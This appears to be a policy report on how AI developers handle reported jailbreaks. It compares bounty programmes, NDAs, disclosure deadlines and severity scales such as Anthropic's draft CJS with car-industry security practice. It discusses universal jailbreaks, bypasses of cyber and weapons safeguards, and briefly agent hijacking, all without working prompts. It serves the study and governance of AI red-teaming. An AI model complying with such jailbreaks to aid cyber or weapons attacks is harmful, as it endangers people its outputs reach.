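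Anthropic has three routes for reporting jailbreaks. Its public bounty excludes them but gives an email address for reporting them. A private programme covers jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic also opened a programme for jailbreaks that get that model to help with cyberattacks.

The table compares how the programmes treat someone who has found a jailbreak. A dash means that the company sets no such term for jailbreaks, usually because its programme excludes them.

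| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Who may report | Reward | Confidentiality and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | None | Anyone, for security flaws | Up to $172,000 for security flaws | Security flaws stay secret until fixed; the two sides then agree a timeline |
| OpenAI safety | None | Anyone, for other safety flaws | Up to $7,500 for those flaws | – |
| OpenAI biology | Universal, for biological risks | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | Confidentiality agreement; publication only with consent |
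| Anthropic public bounty | By separate email | Anyone not under US sanctions | None for jailbreaks | Security flaws stay secret until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic weapons-related | Universal, for the four weapon types | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Confidentiality agreement, even after a fix; publication only with consent |
| Anthropic cyber | Cyberattack help from Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No confidentiality agreement; publication once the timing is coordinated |
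| Google AI | None; feedback buttons instead | Anyone, for security and abuse flaws | Up to $30,000 for those flaws | – |
| Meta | None | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | By separate email | Anyone | None for jailbreaks | – |
| Microsoft AI (2024 terms) | None if only the attacker sees the output | – | – | – |

### Legal protection for the finder

US copyright law long hindered research on cars. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including car software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2015, the Librarian exempted good-faith security research on vehicles despite opposition from General Motors and other carmakers, but delayed the exemption by a year.

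The Librarian has renewed the exemption in every round since, most recently in October 2024, and has relaxed its conditions. Researchers no longer have to work in a "controlled environment", for example, though they must still take care not to harm anyone. The exemption gives no protection under other laws, so someone who probes a carmaker's servers rather than a car they own also has to consider the federal anti-hacking law. The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue.

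In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for their own exemption to cover testing generative models for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office advised against it, and the Librarian refused it. The Office argued largely that the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' terms of service and not from section 1201.

A researcher can buy a used car and take it apart without the maker's permission, but can use a hosted model only through an account. Copyright reform would therefore do little for people who test models, and the developer's own promise matters much more.

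Carmakers made such promises gradually. When General Motors opened its reporting programme in January 2016, it promised not to sue researchers who avoided causing harm, obeyed the law and published only after GM had confirmed a fix. Under these terms, a researcher could never publish a flaw that GM left unfixed. Tesla's 2018 policy was more generous. Owners could register a car for research, and good-faith changes to its software would not void the warranty. Tesla also offered to help restore the software if the research disabled the car.

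Anthropic's safe harbour is closer to GM's. The company alone decides what counts as good faith, and it makes no promise about researchers' accounts. Whether the safe harbour covers jailbreaks is also unclear, because Anthropic puts them out of scope in its policy but invites people to report them by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this kind of uncertainty may keep researchers from reporting at all. Anthropic would remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that extends the safe harbour to jailbreak reports and the accounts used for them.

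A company's promise cannot protect finders from every legal risk. In many countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime whatever the motive, so a finder who saves such images from a model as evidence may commit an offence. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only one gave guidance on this. Reporting forms should at least warn people not to attach such material.

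### What companies pay

Carmakers' first bounties for reporting security flaws were small. Fiat Chrysler launched a bounty program in July 2016, a year after researchers took control of a Jeep, and paid between $150 and $1,500 per flaw. GM initially paid nothing, while Tesla, which had started paying in 2015, offered up to $15,000 by late 2018.

AI companies pay much more, but the largest sums are for conventional security flaws. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

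Rewards for universal jailbreaks are rising. OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and raised this to $25,000 the following May for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's cyber programme is the only one in the table that both accepts jailbreaks from anyone and sets out when researchers can publish them, but it pays nothing, so researchers have to choose between being paid and being free to publish.

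Legitimate outside buyers are not much of an alternative. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs a bounty program called 0DIN that buys reports about many companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its trained parameters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself warned earlier that someone with a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

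Money also brings in more testers. For eight days in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards meant to block weapons-related questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers held more than 300,000 chats and four teams earned $55,000 between them. Anthropic has therefore already let strangers test its most sensitive safeguards, though only for eight days and on a model it could switch off afterwards.

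### When car researchers published

The best-known dispute over publishing a car flaw concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip in the car key that lets the engine start only when the right key is present. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University, found weaknesses that could help a thief start a car without its key. They warned the chip's maker in November 2012 and planned to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference the following August.

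Volkswagen, which used the chip in several brands, went to the English High Court. In *Volkswagen v Garcia*, decided in June 2013, Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction that stopped the researchers from publishing the chip's secret algorithm. They had worked it out from locksmiths' software that anyone could buy online. The judge considered the software's origins doubtful enough for Volkswagen to argue that the algorithm was still confidential. He recognised the value of academic freedom, but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

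Volkswagen would have accepted a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers refused to remove it because other scientists needed it to check their results properly. After the two sides settled, the paper appeared at the same conference in August 2015, 33 months after the first warning, with one sentence removed.

The delay may have protected some owners, but the software containing the algorithm had been on sale since 2009, so determined thieves could already have extracted it. The case also suggests how narrow such a dispute can be, since only one sentence was removed from the paper after two years of litigation and negotiation. Agreeing at the outset on who would decide about redactions might have saved most of that time.

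Two more recent cases went much faster because the flaws were on the carmakers' servers. In June 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could abuse Kia's dealer website to locate a car, unlock it and start its engine, knowing only its licence plate. They reported the flaw on 11 June, and Kia told them 64 days later, on 14 August, that it had fixed the problem. The researchers checked the fix and published on 26 September, 107 days after their report.

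Curry and Shubham Shah then found a flaw in a Subaru employee website that exposed similar controls and a year of each car's location history. They reported it late on 20 November 2024, and Subaru fixed it the next day. They published on 23 January 2025, 64 days after the report. No regulator set a deadline in either case, and the researchers chose to wait weeks after the fix before publishing.

A hosted AI model is more like these websites than like a chip in a key, but publishing a jailbreak after a fix is riskier than publishing a website flaw. Once Subaru had fixed the flaw in its website, the published method no longer worked. But after a developer blocks a jailbreak, a slightly altered version may still work on the same model or a competitor's.

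### The argument over confidentiality agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both require a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, for their weapons-related programmes. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement covers all jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", unless the company expressly consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement has an end date.

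Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They accept that publishing a working jailbreak before a fix could cause serious harm, but they object that the agreements go well beyond what that risk requires.

An embargo in computer security traditionally lasts a few months, and the finder can tell other affected companies in the meantime. An NDA without an end date keeps a finding secret after the danger has passed. It is also unclear whether a researcher who has signed one company's NDA may tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Such NDAs keep governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect the developers' reputations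 more than they protect the public.

They also think the agreements deter people from reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it. Many jailbreakers publish on social media instead. It is hard to know how many would use a private channel with better terms, since some clearly enjoy the attention.

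There is a good case for some secrecy about weapons-related jailbreaks, because even an honest researcher's report could do damage if it leaked. Companies can eventually patch software that a published cyberattack exploits, but there is no equivalent fix for a published pathogen recipe. The evidence for such a jailbreak often contains the dangerous material itself, and a prompt that no longer works on one model may work on another whose developer has never heard of it.

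Barton-Cooper and Gleave largely accept this. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. People still disagree about whether a general description would help an attacker much. It might if the developer has patched only one form of the jailbreak. But a bare statement that someone broke a model's biological safeguards in March and the company fixed them in May would help an attacker very little, and current agreements can forbid even that.

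The same two authors argue that Anthropic's cyber programme is so much more open than its weapons programme because of public pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government's intervention. The difference in danger is also a plausible reason. It would justify stricter rules for prompts and outputs in the weapons programme, but hardly a permanent ban on mentioning a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed.

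Anthropic sets much stricter deadlines when it reports flaws in other organisations' software. From January 2027 it will publish high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). It will wait 45 days for other flaws and seven days for those that attackers are already exploiting. If nobody answers the first report, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. It will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, which would presumably include much of the software in cars.

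Anthropic explains the change by saying that AI now helps people fix flaws faster and makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Both reasons apply at least partly to jailbreaks of its own models. Yet a researcher who reports a security flaw to Anthropic must wait for the company's written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, and a deadline would let them exercise that right if the company stopped replying.

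### Transluce's 60-day policy

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets such a deadline as a finder in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. It wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

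Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Security vulnerabilities include the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that give access to offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation and most other bad behaviour by a model. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws, because there may be no quick fix and the public may benefit from knowing at once.

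For a universal jailbreak of a publicly available model, the policy would normally work like this:

1. Transluce tells the developer privately. If it reasonably believes the jailbreak works on other companies' models, it may tell them too.
2. The developer has up to 60 days before publication. Transluce will generally extend this only by mutual agreement, and only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.
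3. Transluce publishes the finding with representative examples, but withholds details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as how to produce a dangerous pathogen.
4. It may also keep some of the attack prompts secret, so that it can test later whether the developer fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples.

The policy also gives developers a reason to treat researchers well. Transluce may skip the private warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Skipping the warning could also put the developer's users at risk, but Transluce can limit the harm by withholding the dangerous details.

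Sixty days is a reasonable default, though somewhat arbitrary. Subaru would have met it easily, while Kia would have missed it by four days and needed an extension. A hosted model's developer can often add a classifier within weeks, so 60 days should usually be enough for a first defence, though perhaps not for retraining the model. However, if Transluce signs an NDA to get privileged access to a model, the NDA can override the policy, so organisations with better access may be less free to publish.

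A developer could adopt matching terms without waiting for a law. It could accept reports of serious jailbreaks from anyone, acknowledge them within the three business days that OpenAI and Anthropic already aim for with security reports, and let the finder publish a general account after 60 days. Prompts and outputs that could help someone build weapons would stay secret while they remained dangerous. The finder could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

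These terms work less well when nobody can make a fix. Transluce's policy mentions open-weight models as a case where it may withhold dangerous details. The Megamos researchers had a similar problem, since Volkswagen could not fix the chips in millions of cars with a software update. Their paper still gave buyers and insurers a reason to demand better immobilisers in new cars. A general account of an open-weight model's weakness, without the prompts, could likewise help people choosing their next model.

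## Judging how serious a reported flaw is

A company that receives several reports at once has to decide which to handle first. Carmakers have an engineering method for this and, in the United States, a legal test for when they must recall a car. AI developers have only drafts so far, including one that Anthropic published in July 2026 for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

### How carmakers rate a flaw

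Carmakers use threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, a method set out in ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers carry it out while designing a car and can repeat it when someone reports a flaw. They list the parts and data worth protecting, then work out what an attacker could do to each and what damage would follow. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives an example in which forged messages to the computer that controls the brakes would make braking unreliable.

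Engineers rate the damage in four categories: safety, money, operation (whether the car still works) and privacy. They rate each as severe, major, moderate or negligible, and may add categories if they can justify them. They derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, a standard on dangerous failures in car electronics. Black Duck, a software security company, stresses that the ratings must reflect harm to road users, so damage to the carmaker's own business doesn't count.

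They rate the ease of the attack separately, from very low to high. A common way to do this is to give points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access to the car that an attacker needs, with more points for a harder attack.

A matrix then combines the two ratings into a risk level. Carmakers can design their own, and one might look like this, with 5 as the highest risk:

| Damage | Very low ease | Low ease | Medium ease | High ease |
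|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risk rating is the same all the way across the bottom row, so an easier attack does not raise the risk if the damage is negligible. The example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 has the same feature, according to itemis, a company that sells software for these assessments.

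Suppose a researcher reports that someone within Bluetooth range can switch off a car's headlights while it is moving. The carmaker might rate the flaw like this:

1. Losing the headlights on an unlit road could kill someone, so the safety damage is severe. The operational damage is major, because the owner can't rely on the car at night. The financial damage is moderate and the privacy damage negligible.
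2. An expert (6 points) needs about a month (4) and some restricted technical documents (3) to build the attack. The attacker must stay close to the moving car (4) but needs only an ordinary laptop (0). The total is 17, and this carmaker counts 14 to 19 points as medium ease.
3. Severe damage and medium ease give a safety risk of 4. The other risks are 3 for operation, 2 for money and 1 for privacy. The carmaker acts on the highest.

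If someone then publishes a phone app that carries out the attack, only the 4 points for staying near the car remain. The attack's ease rating rises to high and the safety risk to 5, although the car has not changed.

The numbers look more exact than they are. A second engineer might think a competent amateur (3 points) could build the attack in a week (1). That would bring the original total down to 11, which this carmaker counts as high ease, and the risk would be 5 from the start.

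### When US law requires a recall

US recall law has no such scale. A manufacturer must recall a car if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if nobody has been hurt, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer disagrees. Regulators and courts judge case by case whether a risk is unreasonable, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.

The headlight flaw would probably meet the test whether its risk level was 4 or 5, but even a severe privacy leak probably would not. The Subaru website flaw, for example, could count as severe privacy damage under ISO/SAE 21434, but leaked location data does not make a car more likely to crash.

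AI developers could use both a severity scale and a legal threshold. The scale helps a company sort its reports, but only the threshold obliges it to fix flaws, though companies are left unsure about borderline cases.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is developing its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with members of Project Glasswing, the programme that gives trusted partners access to Mythos 5. Anthropic names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among these members. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

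Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works for. A jailbreak that works for only one software vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
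- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public method gets the full score. A method scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. A jailbreak that gives expert hackers real help but works only for someone very good at prompting AI models would score high for gain and low for ease. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because if only an expert can tell which outputs work, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

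If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise graders add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

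Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with other unfixed ones. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

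### Why the same output can score differently

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw at different times, with the model doing essentially the same thing each time. In December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have greatly increased an attacker's capabilities. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

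This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. Blocking a model from doing what ordinary scanners already do protects almost nobody and hinders people defending their own systems. Anthropic used the same reasoning to argue that the June bypass of Fable 5 was minor, but US officials disagreed.

The rating is hard to check, however, unless the grader records its date and the tools used for comparison. Without that record, someone who reads "CJS-0" a year later can't tell whether the jailbreak was always harmless or whether other tools could do the same things by the time it was rated.

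### Rating an invented jailbreak

Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to find unknown vulnerabilities in hospital booking software. For simplicity, each axis here runs from 0 to 4, and totals of 1 to 4 count as CJS-1, 5 to 8 as CJS-2, 9 to 12 as CJS-3 and 13 to 16 as CJS-4. These cut-offs are invented for the example and aren't Anthropic's.

The developer scores capability gain at 3, because the model greatly speeds up expert hackers but some of its findings are wrong. Breadth scores 1, because the method works on only a few related kinds of software, and ease scores 2, because a fairly skilled user needs several attempts. Discoverability is 0 while the researcher keeps the method confidential. The table shows how the rating would change if the method leaked, and how it would change again once ordinary security tools could find the same vulnerabilities.

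| Axis | When reported | After a leak | After other tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Level | CJS-2 | CJS-3 | CJS-0 |

The developer could also raise the level to CJS-3 on the first day, for example if one of the vulnerabilities affected software that most hospitals use.

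The leak raises the level even though the model's answers have not changed. A developer that responds slowly to a confidential report because it scored low is therefore relying on nobody else finding the method.

Adding the scores also has a drawback that the car matrix mostly avoids. On this simplified scale, a public, easy and very broad jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, or critical. A secret, difficult jailbreak that gives experts a major new capability against one target would score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, or low. Graders can raise a level, which corrects the second result but not the first. In the car matrix, moderate damage never gets above 3, however easy the attack. A similar cap for jailbreaks with a small capability gain would probably improve the CJS scale.

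### The four axes proposed by CNAS

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria. CNAS intends the axes for a government assessment and attaches no points to them.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
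| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

CNAS's universality covers more than CJS's breadth because the CJS scale is limited to cyberattacks. A jailbreak that also worked for biological weapons requests would get no extra points under CJS, though graders could raise its level. CNAS's axes would therefore work better for a government office that receives reports on every subject.

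The most useful addition is depth, meaning how long a task a jailbroken model will carry out. If the model answers only one forbidden question, the attacker still has to do most of the work, but a model that keeps complying for hours may do that work itself. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges well before it could do so for longer tasks, so officials can't assume that a reported jailbreak works on longer tasks. Ease of weaponization partly reflects depth, since it rises when the model does more of the work, but it also depends on how many attempts the prompt takes, so scoring depth separately would make differences in depth clearer.

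Neither proposal has an axis for what the jailbroken model is connected to. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, points out that the same jailbreak is much more serious in a model with control over a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Carmakers have the same problem with parts from suppliers. A flaw in a wireless unit may be minor by itself but severe in a car where that unit can send messages to the brakes. The model's developer can rate the jailbreak in general, but each business customer would have to rate it again for its own product.

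### Attackers and victims

A car hacker is usually a stranger who mainly harms the car's owner and passengers, while a jailbreaker is usually the AI developer's own customer and may harm people who have never used the model. There are exceptions, since a car owner who lowers the odometer reading cheats the next buyer, and hidden text that hijacks an AI agent can harm the person using it.

TARA's focus on road users covers most of the people a hacked car could hurt, including pedestrians. A developer can't identify a jailbreak's victims in the same way, because who gets hurt depends on what the customer does with the model's answer. The CJS scale largely avoids this problem by measuring how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, which developers can test.

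Graders should still consider the likely damage. Two jailbreaks might be equally broad, easy to use and discoverable, but one might help someone attack online games and the other a water supply. TARA's categories of safety, money, operation and privacy would help graders explain why the second deserves a higher level.

The difference also affects what a company learns from complaints. Owners notice when their cars are stolen or their headlights fail, and they have good reason to tell the carmaker. A customer who jailbreaks a model to commit a crime will not report it, and the victim may never find out that a model was involved. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak is harmless.

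Access is also less of an obstacle to a jailbreaker than to a car thief, who may have to get near the car. A jailbreaker can retry from an ordinary account until the developer notices and closes it. A developer could reasonably count good monitoring as an obstacle, but only if it has tested whether that monitoring detects the jailbreak.

### When competitors have the same flaw

If two carmakers fit the same faulty lock, owners of both makes are still exposed to theft. The flaw may even become more dangerous, because thieves have more reason to build a tool that opens both. It would not make sense for a carmaker to give the lock a lower risk rating just because a competitor's cars are equally easy to steal.

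An attacker can choose between AI models, so a jailbreak of one adds little danger if several others already give the same help to anyone who asks. The CJS scale therefore compares what each jailbreak provides with what is already available.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that works the opposite way from the CJS scale, rising when a jailbreak affects more companies' models. Each approach makes sense for its purpose. 0DIN buys and ranks methods, and a method that works on five companies' models needs five fixes. The CJS scale is meant to help one developer decide how much danger its own model adds.

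The CJS approach can excuse every developer from fixing a shared flaw. If the same jailbreak works on five equally capable models, each developer could say that attackers can get the same help from the other four, score the jailbreak's capability gain as zero, and do nothing. Yet if all five fixed the flaw, attackers would lose that help.

This is a realistic concern because safeguards differ between companies. In July, FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. If graders count whatever a jailbroken competitor can do as an existing tool, weak safeguards at one company will lower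 the severity rating of jailbreaks at another.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of large AI developers, compares fixed baselines with ones that move as other models appear, without settling which is better. A moving baseline keeps up with the real risk but may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk that no single company causes. A fixed baseline is more consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards.

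Graders could report two figures for capability gain, one measured against today's tools and one against the tools of a fixed date. The first would help a developer decide what to fix now, and the second would show whether the total danger was growing. The comparison with today's tools should count competing models only for what they give ordinary users without a jailbreak. An attacker with $300 to spend may not care whether a jailbreak is needed, but a developer's flaw should not be rated less serious because a competitor has left its own flaw open.

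### Who should do the grading

Developers benefit from a low severity score because it makes a slow fix easier to defend and gives officials less reason to intervene. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a serious finding brings them more attention and often more money. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings. The companies alone also decide when to update their safeguards, and they don't guarantee that they will act on a given finding.

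The rule against lowering a CJS level gives some protection, but a developer can still choose low scores on the axes initially, and a capability gain of zero decides the outcome regardless of the other scores. A published scale at least lets a researcher dispute each score, which is impossible with a bounty programme's unpublished rubric.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility. It favors a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented among the founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

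The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own scale, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). It would grade jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, the software industry's 0-to-10 severity score. One scale from an industry association is better than a separate one for each company, but developers would still set the criteria.

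People can also misuse CVSS severity scores. US federal agencies long based their deadlines for fixing software on CVSS, although the basic score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw. According to Resilient Cyber, the federal cybersecurity agency has replaced those deadlines with a decision method that considers more than the score. AI developers can search their own logs for signs that a jailbreak is in use, and should raise its severity level if they find any.

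CNAS would have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency do the grading. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models. Those tests would provide much of the evidence for judging capability gain, and a single developer may struggle to run them all. But government graders may be slow, and foreign developers and researchers may not trust an American intelligence agency with their findings.

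Carmakers first rate the flaws in their own vehicles, and an authority can then overrule them by refusing approval or, in the United States, ordering a recall. A similar arrangement would suit jailbreaks. The developer knows its model best and could give a provisional score within a few days, along with its reasons and the tools it used for comparison. If the researcher who reported the jailbreak disagreed, an outside body such as CAISI could repeat the tests and set a higher level, and the developer would have to handle the jailbreak at that level.

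## Telling other affected companies and the authorities

A flaw reported to one company may also exist in other companies' products. Carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, and AI developers train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak written for one model may work on several. Whoever learns of such a flaw has to decide which other companies to warn, and when. The law may also require a report to an authority, although most AI reporting rules apply only after someone has suffered harm.

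### PerfektBlue and the fourth carmaker

PerfektBlue is a set of four vulnerabilities in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that OpenSynergy sells to the car industry. The company PCA Cyber Security found them and demonstrated attacks on infotainment systems (the screen, audio and phone connection) from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. According to *PerfektBlue Bluetooth attack allows hacking infotainment systems of Mercedes, Volkswagen, and Skoda* (Paganini, 2025), an attacker who took over the system could track the car, record sound and read the owner's phone book.

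The researchers did not show that an attacker could get from the infotainment system to the steering. Volkswagen ruled this out in a statement reported in heise's *PerfektBlue*, but heise found that claim questionable because known attacks on cars have often begun there.

Most of the dates below come from Paganini. OpenSynergy's short statement *PerfektBlue* (2025) confirms when the patches went out, and Mercedes gave heise the date researchers contacted the carmaker.

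| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | PCA reports the flaws to OpenSynergy |
| 15 July 2024 | OpenSynergy confirms them and starts work on patches |
| September 2024 | OpenSynergy supplies patches to its customers |
| November 2024 | Researchers contact Mercedes |
| Early June 2025 | PCA confirms that a fourth carmaker's models are vulnerable and tells its security team |
| 10 June 2025 | PCA tells OpenSynergy that it plans to publish on 2 July |
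| 23 June 2025 | The fourth carmaker says it has received no official notice or patch through its supply chain |
| 7 July 2025 | PCA publishes, without naming the fourth carmaker |

OpenSynergy had patches ready about four months after the report, which is reasonable for software inside cars. But nine months later, a carmaker using that software had heard about the flaws only from the researchers. CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems* attributes the delay to complex automotive supply chains. A software supplier often sells to the company that builds the infotainment unit, which sells the unit to the carmaker, so a warning may have to pass through several companies. It is unclear where this warning was held up.

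R155 holds carmakers responsible for managing their suppliers, but it sets no deadline for a supplier to pass on a warning. Carmakers could set a deadline in their contracts and require every company in the chain to confirm that it received the warning.

Each carmaker also needs the warning to assess its own risk, because customers adapt the BlueSDK framework and choose how a phone pairs with the car. On some devices an attacker might need no help from the owner, while Volkswagen says its owners must put the system into pairing mode and then accept the connection. heise considered the danger generally much lower than the researchers had suggested.

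PCA could contact carmakers directly instead of going through the supply chain, but it first had to find out which ones used the software. Its researchers had worked from compiled software without the source code (Doyle, 2025, *PerfektBlue*), and outsiders in that position rarely have a supplier's customer list. The supplier has one, so it is usually the best party to send the warning. A finder can ask the supplier to confirm that every customer has received the warning, and consider the answer when setting the publication date.

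### How carmakers warn each other

The car industry shares such warnings through the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC). Fourteen carmakers set it up in 2015, following a model from a 1998 US presidential directive on protecting critical infrastructure, and opened it to suppliers the next year. According to Auto-ISAC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its members account for more than 99% of light-duty vehicles in North America. Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, put the membership at more than 80 companies (Simshauser, in *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Keynote*).

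An Auto-ISAC member that discovers a threat or vulnerability can submit it through a private portal. Auto-ISAC removes the member's name unless it wants to be identified. Its analysts combine submissions with information from governments, academics and other sources. They then send members an alert that generally describes the problem, its severity and possible fixes. Membership is voluntary, and members choose what to submit.

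Outsiders can also send findings to Auto-ISAC, but it does not coordinate disclosure. A researcher can't rely on it to negotiate an embargo or check that every carmaker has a patch. Because its alerts go to members privately, the public can't tell which flaws it has handled or whether it circulated a warning about PerfektBlue.

No government agency can see what a member submits to Auto-ISAC without that member's approval. This probably encourages sharing, since a carmaker can warn its competitors without giving a regulator evidence for a recall. It also means regulators can't depend on Auto-ISAC to learn about dangerous flaws. Simshauser invited companies to tell NHTSA about newly discovered vulnerabilities themselves, but US law requires this only for safety defects.

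### When a jailbreak works on several companies' models

The four carmakers had the same flaws because they used the same software. When a jailbreak works on several AI models, the shared weakness usually doesn't come from a common supplier, because each developer trained its own model and built its own safeguards. Nobody can issue one patch for all of them or check a customer list to see who needs a warning, so someone has to try the jailbreak on each model to find out which developers to warn.

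The person who finds a flaw often has to tell the other affected companies. Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers repeatedly asked them where to report flaws affecting several developers, and that the answer was usually to fill in several different forms. They also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Some bounty agreements leave it unclear whether the finder may tell a second company.

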